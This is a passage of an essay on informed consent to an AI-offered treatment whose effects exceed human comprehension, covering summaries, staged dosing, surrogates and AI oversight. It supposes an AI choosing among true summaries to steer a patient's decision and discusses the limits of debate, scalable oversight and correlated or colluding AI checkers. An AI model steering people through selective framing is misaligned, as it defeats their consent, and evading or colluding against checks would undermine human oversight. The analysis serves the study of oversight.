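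Models can also add unsupported claims to consent texts. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, compared consent texts that physicians had written for 70 rheumatology patients with texts that the model DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote from the same records. The rate of hallucinations, claims that the patient's records did not support, was 27.1% for the model and zero for the physicians. Omissions did not differ significantly. Three rheumatologists who didn't know the source of each text still rated the model's texts higher overall, with a median score of 60 against 50.

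Fewer studies have measured whether readers understand simplified text better. In the largest, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), Google tested its own system on 4,563 people, who read difficult passages about medicine, law and other subjects, but not consent forms. Simplifying the passages raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, which suggests that simplification helps most where the original is hardest.

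In one trial that Dababneh and colleagues describe, patients who could ask a chatbot questions understood the risks of a heart examination significantly better than those who heard about them only from a physician. Another trial found better understanding before vasectomies, but clinicians rated the patients' understanding. Koliou and colleagues report that studies of AI-written forms in plastic, oral and general surgery did not show that the forms improved comprehension or decisions. Language models can clearly make consent documents easier to read, but it is much less clear that patients then choose as they would with full information.

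### Facts that matter only to some patients

Even a perfect writer can't tell which facts to keep without knowing what the patient cares about. Suppose a summary of an operation leaves out a risk of slight numbness in two fingertips, and patients who read it value surgery at 70 and no surgery at 55. For most patients, learning about the risk would lower the value of surgery to 68, and they would still choose surgery. For a violinist, it might lower the value to 40, and she would refuse. The summary's e is therefore 2 for most patients and 30 for the violinist.

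Google's system, for example, used a model to check each rewritten passage for errors and counted two points for leaving out a claim entirely, whatever the claim was about. Oh and colleagues told GPT-4o to retain "all essential information", but information about the fingertips is essential only to some readers.

One remedy is to ask the patient what matters to her before writing the summary. Koliou and colleagues warn that an AI should not infer her values from demographic data. A system might assume, for example, that a 70-year-old violinist had retired. A superintelligence that had talked with Maya for an hour might tailor a summary to her better than any doctor could. But people can list only the concerns they think of, and those won't include how they feel about an effect they can't imagine.

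### Choosing among true summaries

True summaries of the same facts can lead a person to different choices. Suppose a drug lowers someone's risk of a stroke from 2% to 1%. A doctor can truthfully say that it halves the risk, or that 98 out of 100 similar people will avoid a stroke without it and 99 with it. A patient might accept the drug after hearing the first summary and refuse it after the second. At least one of the summaries must be inadequate for her, but she can't tell which.

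The amount of detail can also influence whether people consent. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* cites a 1998 review which suggested that people tend to consent less often when they get more information and more time to reflect. A researcher who wants volunteers therefore has a reason to leave out detail, and someone could also add detail to discourage people from volunteering.

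Whoever picks the summary can therefore steer the decision, within the earlier bound. If nobody would notice errors of up to 10 points, that person can lower one option's score by 10 points and raise its rival's by 10, which reverses any lead of less than 20 points.

In *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting*, researchers had GPT-4o answer common questions about clinical trials. They asked for clear, empathetic answers of at most 50 words, and added that the goal was "to encourage people’s participation by providing positive evidence". They published this instruction, and higher participation in trials may be good. But a reader who saw only the answer couldn't tell that it had been written to recruit her.

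Maya's AI could predict her response to thousands of true summaries and pick one that would make her say yes. A rule against lying would not prevent this. A better rule would require a summary that leads her to the choice she would make with full information. But full information also has to be presented in some order and wording, and if her choice depends on those, there may be no single choice for the summary to preserve.

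### Outcomes with no settled value

The bound assumes that each option has a value to the patient and that the summary gets this value slightly wrong. This assumption is reasonable for knee surgery. The patient knows what pain and walking are like, so her existing values do much to determine what the operation is worth to her, even though she has never had it.

If an outcome lies outside human concepts, as Conitzer thinks some may, Maya's values may not settle whether it is good or bad. If they don't, e is undefined rather than just very large, because there is no correct value to measure the error from.

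Asking what Maya would choose if she understood the effects may not define the value, because she might need a different kind of mind to understand them, and that mind might care about different things. Its choice would not obviously be hers, just as a human who has studied ants does not have an ant's values. Even if the AI's summary led Maya to the choice this other mind would make, it would be unclear whether the summary had preserved any of her own values.

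### What Maya's summary can contain

Some of the most important facts about Maya's treatment can be stated simply without losing anything: her odds with and without it, that nobody can undo it, and that it has effects nobody can describe. She could pass a teach-back on all of them.

The odds alone strongly favor accepting. If five good years are worth 100 to her and an early death is worth 0, accepting seems worth 90 and refusing 10. She already understands what refusing involves, so nearly all the error is in her estimate of accepting, which is still the better choice as long as the indescribable effects make the treatment less than 80 points worse than it seems. That margin is very wide, but even a small chance of a terrible enough result could eliminate it. Only the AI could tell her that the effects stay within the margin, and only if they have a definite value for her.

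The admission about indescribable effects resembles a sentence in the concise HIV form: "There may also be risks that we do not know about now." But those researchers did not know what the risks were, whereas the AI knows what the effects are.

Admitting that the effects exist is still a real disclosure in one respect, because Maya can act on it by refusing, asking for a treatment without such effects, or asking who profits if she accepts. She would have good reason to feel deceived if the AI had left it out. She would learn much less from the admission if the AI attached it to every treatment it offered, because it would no longer help her distinguish between them.

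A simplified summary can warn a patient that a treatment has effects she cannot comprehend, but it does not describe those effects. Suppose an AI can offer a patient named Maya two irreversible treatments with the same odds. By her own values, the effects she cannot comprehend would be harmless in one treatment and horrifying in the other. An honest summary would be identical for both, so she would give the same answer to both. With full information, she would accept one and refuse the other. The summary is therefore inadequate for at least one of the treatments, however well she understands it.

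Even if the AI can't describe the effects themselves, it could narrow this gap by describing how they would change her everyday life. It might be able to tell her whether she would still recognize her children, enjoy their company, sleep well and want to go on living. Each answer would rule out some of the treatments she has most reason to fear. But even if the AI gave reassuring answers to every question she thought to ask, the treatment could still change something she would have cared about if she had known it could change.

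## Consent in stages

If nobody can describe an effect to Maya in advance, she might still be able to try a little of it and then decide whether to have more. She would make several small decisions instead of one large one, knowing more each time. Medical researchers already work this way when they give a new drug to people for the first time.

### Rising doses and stopping rules

In a first-in-human trial, researchers start with a dose they expect to be too weak to do much. If it harms nobody in the first group of volunteers, a second group gets a larger dose, and so on. In *Two randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, dose-escalation phase 1 studies evaluating BTH1677*, for example, 24 healthy volunteers received an experimental drug or a placebo in five successive groups, and the dose rose from 0.5 to 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A panel had to review each group's safety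 data before approving the next increase.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* recommends that in early drug trials, one volunteer in each group normally receive the drug before the others, so that an unexpected reaction harms one person and not the whole group. Researchers must write stopping rules in advance. With healthy volunteers, they should stop after one serious reaction to the drug, or after severe reactions in two members of the same group. If a safety problem emerges, they should tell participants before anyone's next planned dose, so that volunteers can reconsider their consent. The size of each dose increase should depend partly on how reliably researchers can detect harm before it becomes irreversible.

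These precautions are largely a response to disasters. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412 at the same time. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, reports that the dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that had been safe in animals, but all six went into intensive care with failing organs. If the researchers had treated one person and waited, they would probably have spared the other five. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes a 2016 trial in Rennes in which a volunteer died. Researchers had already tested other drugs of the same type in people, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. The agency revised its guideline after the Rennes trial.

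With such precautions, a volunteer knows that the drug's effects are uncertain, and also that the dose is small and that doctors are watching her and will stop if something goes wrong. But each volunteer often receives only one of the doses, so the fifth group benefits from what happened to the first four, and the first volunteer has no earlier human results to learn from.

### Broad and dynamic consent

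A biobank stores blood, tissue and health data for research that nobody has planned yet, so donors can't know in detail what they are agreeing to. One solution is broad consent, in which a donor agrees once to a range of future studies under certain rules. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* describes another, dynamic consent, in which researchers keep donors informed through a digital system, and each donor can agree again, change her preferences or withdraw when researchers propose a new use.

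The CHRIS study of chronic disease in northern Italy has combined the two since 2011. Participants agree to research in broad areas such as heart disease, but they can change some of their choices at any time, including whether the researchers may share their data. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 22 of 13,393 participants changed a choice between 2011 and 2018. They most often changed whether they wanted to hear about findings relevant to their health. Half of those who changed anything did so within about 18 days of consenting, which looks more like second thoughts than a response to later research.

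In a survey, participants still said they valued being able to change their minds. The low number may therefore mean that they were satisfied, but it could also mean that they weren't paying attention, and we can't tell which from the figures. Mascalzoni and colleagues were also describing their own project and did not formally evaluate its outcomes. Independent evidence is limited. In *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study*, Wallace and Miola (2021) note that researchers had published little empirical work with participants in such studies.

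*Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* warns that asking people repeatedly can cause "consent fatigue", and argues that consent loses its validity if it becomes routine. Maya might agree to her eighth dose mainly because she had agreed to the previous seven. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* doubts that dynamic consent gives donors as much autonomy as asking them separately about each study.

### What staging needs

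Each step has to be small enough that a mistake is tolerable. The London volunteers' dose was tiny compared with the doses in the animal tests, but it was an enormous step for a human immune system. The person also has to be able to stop and, ideally, undo what has been done. A biobank donor can ask the researchers to destroy her samples, although this won't erase a study already published.

Consent in stages requires that someone can see the effects of each step before the next one. A drug that damaged the liver for a year without detectable signs would pass every weekly review. What people learn from one step must also apply to the next. In a 1993 trial, the antiviral drug fialuridine killed five patients, and two others needed liver transplants. *Beyond Body Weight* explains that tests in several animal species had given no warning because the damage depended on a transporter found only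 in humans. Even someone who had taken ten safe doses would learn little from them about an eleventh that worked differently.

### How much loss staging prevents

In a simple model, the total harm from a treatment given in stages depends heavily on how likely someone is to notice the harm. Suppose a harmful treatment causes a patient a loss of L at each stage, and at the end of each stage someone notices the harm with probability d and stops the treatment. The treatment then lasts 1/d stages on average, just as it takes six throws on average to get a six with a fair die, so the expected loss is L/d. If L is 1, the expected loss is 2 when d is 0.5 and 20 when d is 0.05.

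If each stage causes a loss L and nobody can notice the harm during the first k stages, those stages add kL to the expected loss. For example, if k is 10 and the chance d of noticing the harm at each later stage is 0.5, the expected loss rises from 2L to 12L. If d is zero, nobody ever has a reason to stop, and staging gives no protection.

Most treatments end, which limits the loss. The table shows the expected loss from a harmful ten-stage treatment in which each stage causes a loss of 1.

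| Chance of noticing the harm at each stage | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.0 |
| 0 | 10.0 |

Smaller steps don't automatically help. If someone splits each stage in two, and each half does half as much harm but is half as noticeable, L and d both halve and L/d stays the same. A 1990 puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn takes this to an extreme. In the version given by the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), a man has a device that passes an electric current through his body. Every week he can earn £10,000 by permanently turning it up one notch, a change he can barely feel, if at all. Each turn seems like an excellent deal, but if he keeps accepting, he ends up in agony.

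The man fails to notice the harm because he compares each week only with the week before. If he compared his pain with how he felt at the start, he would notice it much sooner. The European Medicines Agency similarly advises researchers to review the results of all previous groups together and to consider how far volunteers have changed from their original measurements.

Stopping too readily can also harm the patient. Suppose the ten-stage treatment is good for the patient, but at each of the nine reviews between stages there is a 5% chance that someone mistakes a harmless change for a harmful one. The chance of stopping the treatment early is then about 37%. Maya could lose most of her improved chance of survival because of a false alarm.

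Staged consent therefore requires the ability to recognize harm rather than foresee it. Maya wouldn't have to know in advance what a dose would do, but she or somebody else would have to recognize a bad result when it happened. When the consequences exceed human comprehension, people may be unable to do that either. In Conitzer's story, the ants could not have understood the anteater farms even after the humans had built them.

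### When the treatment changes the person judging it

Maya may be able to recognize an effect that nobody could describe to her. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), L. A. Paul borrows the example of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she first sees something red. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because a person can find out what it is like only by having it. A small first dose might similarly teach Maya what the effect is like, even if no summary could.

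An experience can also be personally transformative, meaning it radically changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Paul thinks that having a first child is usually transformative in both ways. People therefore can't rationally decide whether to become parents by imagining what it would be like, since they can't know how it would feel or what they would come to care about.

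A treatment that changes a person's values creates a problem for consent in stages. Suppose Maya's fourth dose makes her care less about her children. When the interviewer asks whether she wants a fifth, she says she feels fine and would like to go on. She is sincere and nobody has pressured her, but she is judging the treatment by values it has altered.

In the model, this means d could fall as the treatment continues. If d stayed at 0.5, the chance of missing the harm at all ten stages would be about 0.1%. If d started at 0.5 and each dose halved it, that chance would be about 29%.

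Gradual change can be easy to overlook even without treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* observes that married people may drift apart through small changes they notice only once they have become very different.

Asking earlier patients wouldn't fully solve the problem. The same entry describes a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't put into words, so looking seems rational. If a thousand patients were glad they had taken the treatment, Maya might reason the same way. But Paul and Healy, in *Transformative Treatments*, argue that a treatment that radically changes people can create a mismatch between treated and untreated groups that an experiment can't detect. The patients might be glad because the treatment was good by their original values, or because it had changed those values.

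### What later approval is worth

One reply is that approval can be trustworthy even when it comes from changed preferences. Otherwise, no adult could sensibly be glad to have grown up. Similarly, a woman who was unsure about having children and now loves her daughter isn't deceived just because motherhood changed her.

This is a good reply, but it matters how the preferences changed. The philosopher Agnes Callard, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, discusses someone who wants to learn to appreciate wine. At first he has only a vague idea of what he is looking for, but he can reasonably start anyway and understand it better as he learns. His tastes change because he tastes many wines and thinks about them. If Maya's treatment acted directly on her preferences, she might approve of the result without having learned anything in its favour.

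Maya could also protect her present values by writing her own stopping rules before the first dose. For example, she could say that the treatment must stop if she no longer wants to see her children, and ask her family to watch for this. Quinn's solution to his puzzle was similar. According to *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, he thought a reasonable earlier plan still binds a person if it correctly anticipated all the later facts, including the person's new preferences.

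Maya can't meet that condition, because she doesn't know which preferences the treatment will give her. Her rules could cover only the changes she thought of. It is also unclear whether her earlier self should have authority over a later one who is competent and wants to go on living. A reasonable compromise is to continue only if Maya agrees at each stage and nothing has broken her original rules. Either her original rules or a later refusal could then stop the treatment, although stopping it could lead to her death.

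### Two versions of Maya's treatment

Suppose the AI could divide the treatment into ten monthly doses. Each dose would raise Maya's chance of living another five years by eight percentage points, and its effects on her mind would fade within weeks if she stopped. If she disliked the result of the first dose, she could stop, get her old mind back and keep an 18% chance of living another five years.

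Maya could validly accept this offer much more easily. On Dougherty's account, she has to know roughly how bad the major risks are, and for the first dose she could know that the effects would be temporary. Her consent would cover only that dose. Before the second, she could draw on what she had felt and what her family had seen, as well as the AI's summary. She would still need good evidence that the effects faded and that a small dose had only small effects, since the London volunteers' small dose had large ones.

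If the effects were permanent, ten doses would still be better than one, because she could stop before more effects accumulated. But she would have to live with whatever the earlier doses had done.

The treatment the AI actually offers has only one stage, so even if Maya were certain to notice any harm, she would notice it only after all of it had happened. *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (Villiger, 2024) draws the same distinction between ordinary psychotherapy and psychedelic therapy. A patient in psychotherapy usually changes slowly and can reconsider after each session, whereas a single psychedelic session can change someone's values in ways that are hard to reverse.

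Villiger nevertheless thinks that patients can often give informed consent to psychedelic therapy because, even if they can't imagine the experience, they know that they want to escape their present condition and that the therapy is an effective way to do so. Maya also has a terrible condition to escape, and she knows that the treatment would probably keep her alive. But the argument is weaker for her, because nobody can rule out that she would survive in a state she would now consider worse than death.

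Other patients could take the irreversible treatment before Maya, as one volunteer in a drug trial goes before the rest of the group. Because her disease is slow, she might have time to see whether they survived and still recognized their families. The first patient would not have this protection, and it would not help later patients if the treatment did a kind of harm that neither patients nor their families could recognize.

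## Proxies, advisers and independent checks

Maya can't take the treatment in stages, but others can help her respond to the offer. A substitute could decide for her. A supporter could help her think it through and leave the decision to her. A checker could test the AI's claims without knowing anything about her. One person may do several of these jobs, as an investor's purchaser representative does, but each job requires different knowledge.

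### Deciding as the patient would have

When a patient can't decide for herself, doctors usually turn to someone she chose beforehand or to a close relative. This person, called a surrogate, is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made if she were able, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* (Largent, Morain and Karlawish, 2026) explains that a surrogate can rely on the patient's stated wishes or on how she acted in similar situations. A surrogate who knows neither should choose whatever would be best for the patient's well-being, which is called the best-interests standard.

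The standards can conflict. If a committed Jehovah's Witness is unconscious and bleeding, substituted judgment probably means refusing a transfusion, but most doctors would say her best interests require one.

Surrogates are not very good at substituted judgment. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers, getting 68% right. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which discussion was associated with much better guesses.

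Surrogates can score highly without being good at spotting refusals if nearly all patients want the treatment. Another study, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about imaginary strokes. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would accept a standard drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

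The same three researchers then tested a crude general rule, based on opinion surveys, in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The rule assumes that a patient wants life-saving treatment if and only if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It predicted patients' choices correctly in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios, so knowing the patient gave them no measurable advantage over the rule. The scenarios were probably easier than average.

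This doesn't settle whether relatives should decide. Largent and colleagues cite research showing that most older Americans would give their surrogates at least some leeway, so many people may care who decides as well as what that person decides.

### Predicting preferences with AI

An AI might predict a patient's wishes better than relatives do. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes models trained on survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than people's partners. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports a similar figure of about 70% for GPT-4, a much older model than those now in use.

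Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose training a language model on a patient's own data, so that its predictions reflect her values rather than those of people like her. They haven't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They also concede that nobody can fully check a prediction about an incapacitated patient. She can't confirm it at the time, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants.

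Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a model faces a dilemma. If a patient's emails show what she thought about ventilators, her family can read them. If the emails don't show this, the model can at best make a plausible guess based on what similar people want. The second half of the argument is convincing, but the first seems to overlook that the evidence might be spread thinly over thousands of messages that no relative has time to read.

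People's preferences also change as they think about them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people used five imaginary scenarios to train an AI agent to make care decisions for them, and nine revised at least one preference in the process. An accurate prediction of what someone would have said last week may not match what she would say after thinking about a concrete case.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme in the interviews was that surrogates should stay in charge. That arrangement is sensible for a son deciding about his mother's ventilator, because he can compare the prediction with what he knows of her and he understands what a ventilator does.

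Maya doesn't need anyone to predict her present wishes, because she can state them. To help, a predictor would have to predict what she would want if she understood the indescribable effects. None of her past choices involved anything like them, so this is Marchegiani's unhelpful case. As with a summary of the effects, there may be no correct answer. The best-interests standard avoids this problem only if the effects are good or bad for her regardless of what she values, and even then a human surrogate couldn't tell which.

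### Helping a person decide

In supported decision-making, the person makes the decision with someone's help. A supporter might take notes for a man with mild dementia, remind him what the doctor said or help him list the pros and cons. Largent and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a memory and organizational aid improved the ability of people with Alzheimer's disease to consent to research.

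Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities made this approach part of international law. It requires states to recognize that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to provide the support they may need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further and told states to end systems in which someone else decides and provide systems of support instead. When nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee said, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their view of her best interests.

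Jenny Hatch's case shows why campaigners want this. Hatch, who has Down syndrome, was under guardianship in Virginia. She said she had to live in a group home without her phone or laptop, cut off from her friends. In 2013 she won the right to make her own decisions with support, and she moved in with her friends.

Critics, many of them psychiatrists, object that support can't help everyone. An unconscious patient has no decision to support, and somebody has to interpret what she would have wanted, which looks a lot like substituted judgment. A patient with anorexia may want both to live and to refuse food, and it isn't obvious which wish a supporter should help her pursue. A supporter can also steer the person he is helping, and this is harder to detect than a guardian's open decision. These are good objections to abolishing substitutes, but not to trying support first, which the Mental Capacity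 Act already requires in England.

A supporter could make sure Maya asks who profits from the treatment and help her work out what she would regard as worse than death. But support works by lending someone an ability that other people have, such as a better memory. No human supporter has the concepts Maya lacks, and an AI supporter that had them still couldn't pass them on to her.

Article 12 is more useful to Maya because it separates the legal right to decide from performance on a test of mental ability. If the same principle applied to everyone, an AI couldn't take away her right to refuse by making her an offer she couldn't comprehend. But on Dougherty's account, even if she had full legal capacity, she could be so badly placed to decide that the AI couldn't rely on her agreement.

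### Assent without consent

Suppose a woman with dementia understands that researchers want to give her injections as part of a memory study. She likes the idea but can't grasp the risks. Her agreement is assent, which, according to Largent and colleagues, requires at least a minimal understanding of some aspects of the study and the ability to communicate a choice. Assent isn't enough to enrol her, so a surrogate, perhaps her daughter, must also consent.

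Her objection would carry more weight than her agreement. Largent and colleagues say that a person who dissents usually doesn't have to give a reason or show any understanding. Researchers may try to find out what is upsetting her and fix it. But if she keeps objecting, she should normally not take part, even if her daughter wants her to.

Perhaps humans could assent to things they understand too little to consent to. Maya easily meets the requirements for assent, because she knows that the AI is offering a treatment that will affect her mind, and she can say yes or no. Seeking her assent would show her some respect and give her a chance to object.

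Assent is enough only when someone else understands the risks and can refuse on the person's behalf. The woman can agree with a limited understanding of her treatment because her daughter fills that role. Only an AI could fill it for Maya. If the AI that made the offer also authorized the treatment, it would be deciding for her, subject only to her veto.

Even the veto might be overridden. Largent and colleagues allow a narrow exception to respecting dissent, for example when taking part offers a direct benefit that the person can't get any other way. Maya's treatment fits this description. In an ordinary trial, a review board and a surrogate can judge whether the benefit is real. But if an AI could override Maya by citing benefits only it understood, the exception would let it override any dissent.

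### Who authorizes the proxy

Maya's sister knows her values better than most people do, but she can't comprehend the consequences either, so as a proxy she would be guessing too. An AI proxy might understand them, but someone would have to give it authority over Maya's decision, and no human can judge whether it decides well. A second AI could vet the proxy, but someone would have to decide whether to trust the second AI, again without being able to judge how well it does its job.

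The best reply is that choosing a proxy takes less understanding than making the proxy's decisions. Largent and colleagues point out that someone who can't consent to a study may still be able to choose a surrogate. A man who can't follow the details of a drug trial may still know that he wants his wife to decide. Similarly, Maya might be competent to appoint an AI even if she isn't competent to judge the treatment.

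This shows that the chain can end with a person who doesn't understand the treatment. But the man has evidence about his wife from decades of marriage, and a court could replace her if she turned out to be exploiting him. Maya would need comparable evidence about an AI proxy, and a way to remove it. The regress therefore has to end in evidence that people can assess for themselves. That evidence need not cover the whole decision, and people can sometimes check a claim without understanding how anyone arrived at it.

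### What a proof checker settles

The clearest example comes from mathematics, where on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results.

OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether the proof came from a careful mathematician or a machine that might deceive. A reader who trusts the program therefore doesn't have to trust the prover or follow the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a comment by the company noze on an earlier OpenAI release, takes roughly this position. noze says it has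 no standing to judge the results themselves but can discuss how OpenAI guarantees them.

A successful check shows only that a formal statement follows from certain axioms and definitions. A person still has to confirm that the statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that nobody has added a convenient assumption, because a flawless proof may prove the wrong thing. Checking the statement is usually much less work than following the proof, but it takes someone who understands the subject. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that formalization doesn't show whether a result is new or important.

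It also reports that only about 42% of the main results have a formal version. Readers have to assess the rest in the traditional way, and that has already proved necessary. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the panel has not endorsed the findings.

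Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but that count covers just the first day and is a poor guide to how many errors remain. Some of the writing is also hard to check. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) recounts an article by Melissa Lee, whose senior colleague found one manuscript so unclear that, as a journal referee, he would have rejected it immediately. Lee asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the most prominent results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. Its answer doesn't show that the proof is wrong, but a reader who can't follow the mathematics has conflicting outputs from two AI systems and can't tell which is right unless somebody produces a formal proof.

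A proof checker such as Lean would help Maya if someone could formally state what she wants to know, for example that the treatment won't leave her in a condition she would now consider worse than death. The main difficulty is writing that statement. It would need a definition of such a condition, and if the effects lie outside human concepts, no human could confirm that the definition covered them. The proof would also rely on premises about Maya's brain, which Lean can't verify. The checker could still settle narrower questions, such as whether the software controlling her dose can ever exceed a set limit.

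### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

Most claims about a treatment can't be formally proved. Another way to check them is to have two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so the judge can pick the right side even when unable to work out the answer alone.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story the judge had not read. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. For language-model judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

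This is a large improvement, but the setting was favourable. The judges lacked information, but they had the concepts to understand any passage the debaters quoted from the story. In a debate about Maya's treatment, the decisive passage might be one that no human could follow.

The success of oversight also depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it checks. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) modelled chains of oversight, in which a trusted AI checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check one stronger still. This is similar to the regress over Maya's proxy. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. At an overall gap of 400 points, where the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about 9%, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 10.0% of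 the time in a game about finding hidden flaws in code. The figures fell further for stronger systems.

These results come from simplified games with models that are now old, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a superintelligence. But they suggest that adding links to the chain doesn't remove the problem.

A critic could still be very useful to Maya when it finds a harm she can understand. Suppose a second AI is rewarded only for finding a harm in the treatment that it can explain to a human. If it tells her that the treatment would destroy her ability to recognize faces, she can understand this and refuse. If it finds nothing, the treatment may be safe, or it may have harms that nobody can explain to her, so she would learn less from a lack of objections than from an objection.

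### When checkers share a flaw

Using several AI checkers seems likely to catch more harmful treatments than using one. Suppose each of three checkers misses a harmful treatment 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss the same one is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose the three share a flaw that makes them all miss the harm in 5% of cases, perhaps because their developers trained them on the same medical records. In the other 95%, their errors are independent, as before. The chance that all three miss the harm is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is 51 times the chance without the shared flaw.

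The table shows how the chance that every checker misses the harm depends on the number of checkers and on the shared flaw.

| Checkers | No shared flaw | Shared flaw in 1% of cases | Shared flaw in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If all the checkers share a flaw that affects 5% of cases, going from three checkers to ten barely helps. Three checkers whose shared flaw affects only 1% of cases do far better than ten with the 5% flaw.

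Extra checkers also raise false alarms. If each checker wrongly objects to 10% of harmless treatments, independently of the others, and a single objection blocks a treatment, three checkers will block about 27% of harmless treatments and ten about 65%. For patients like Maya, each of those mistakes takes away a large chance of survival.

Shared flaws are a concern in current systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying Maya's three checkers from three firms therefore wouldn't be enough to make them independent.

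### Checking Maya's treatment

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 treatments like Maya's, 1,000 would leave the survivors in a terrible state. If we assume for simplicity that the three checkers never object to a harmless treatment, they approve all 9,000 harmless ones. They also approve about one terrible treatment if their errors are independent, or about 51 if they share the flaw that affects 5% of cases. An approved treatment therefore has about a 0.01% chance of being terrible if the checkers are independent, and about a 0.56% chance if they share the flaw.

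Both figures are much better than the original 10%. On the earlier scale, where five good years are worth 1 and an early death is worth 0, accepting an approved treatment is better for Maya unless a terrible survival is worth less than about −8,000 with independent checkers, or about −157 with the flawed ones. She could reasonably accept if she had good reason to believe these numbers.

Testers could estimate how often all three checkers miss the same harm by secretly mixing treatments with known harms into their work and counting the joint misses. In 1,000 such cases, they would expect about one joint miss from independent checkers and about 51 from checkers with the shared flaw. They could detect this difference even if nobody understood how the checkers worked. The testers should also stop the checkers from communicating with one another or with the AI that proposed the treatment, since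 checkers that settled on an answer together would no longer be independent. Someone without a stake in the treatment should pay for the work.

The tests could include only harms that people already knew how to recognize. If all three checkers learned what counts as harm from human examples, they might all overlook a harm that no human had ever described. This shared flaw could affect nearly every case involving that kind of harm, and Maya would then learn hardly more from three approvals than from one.
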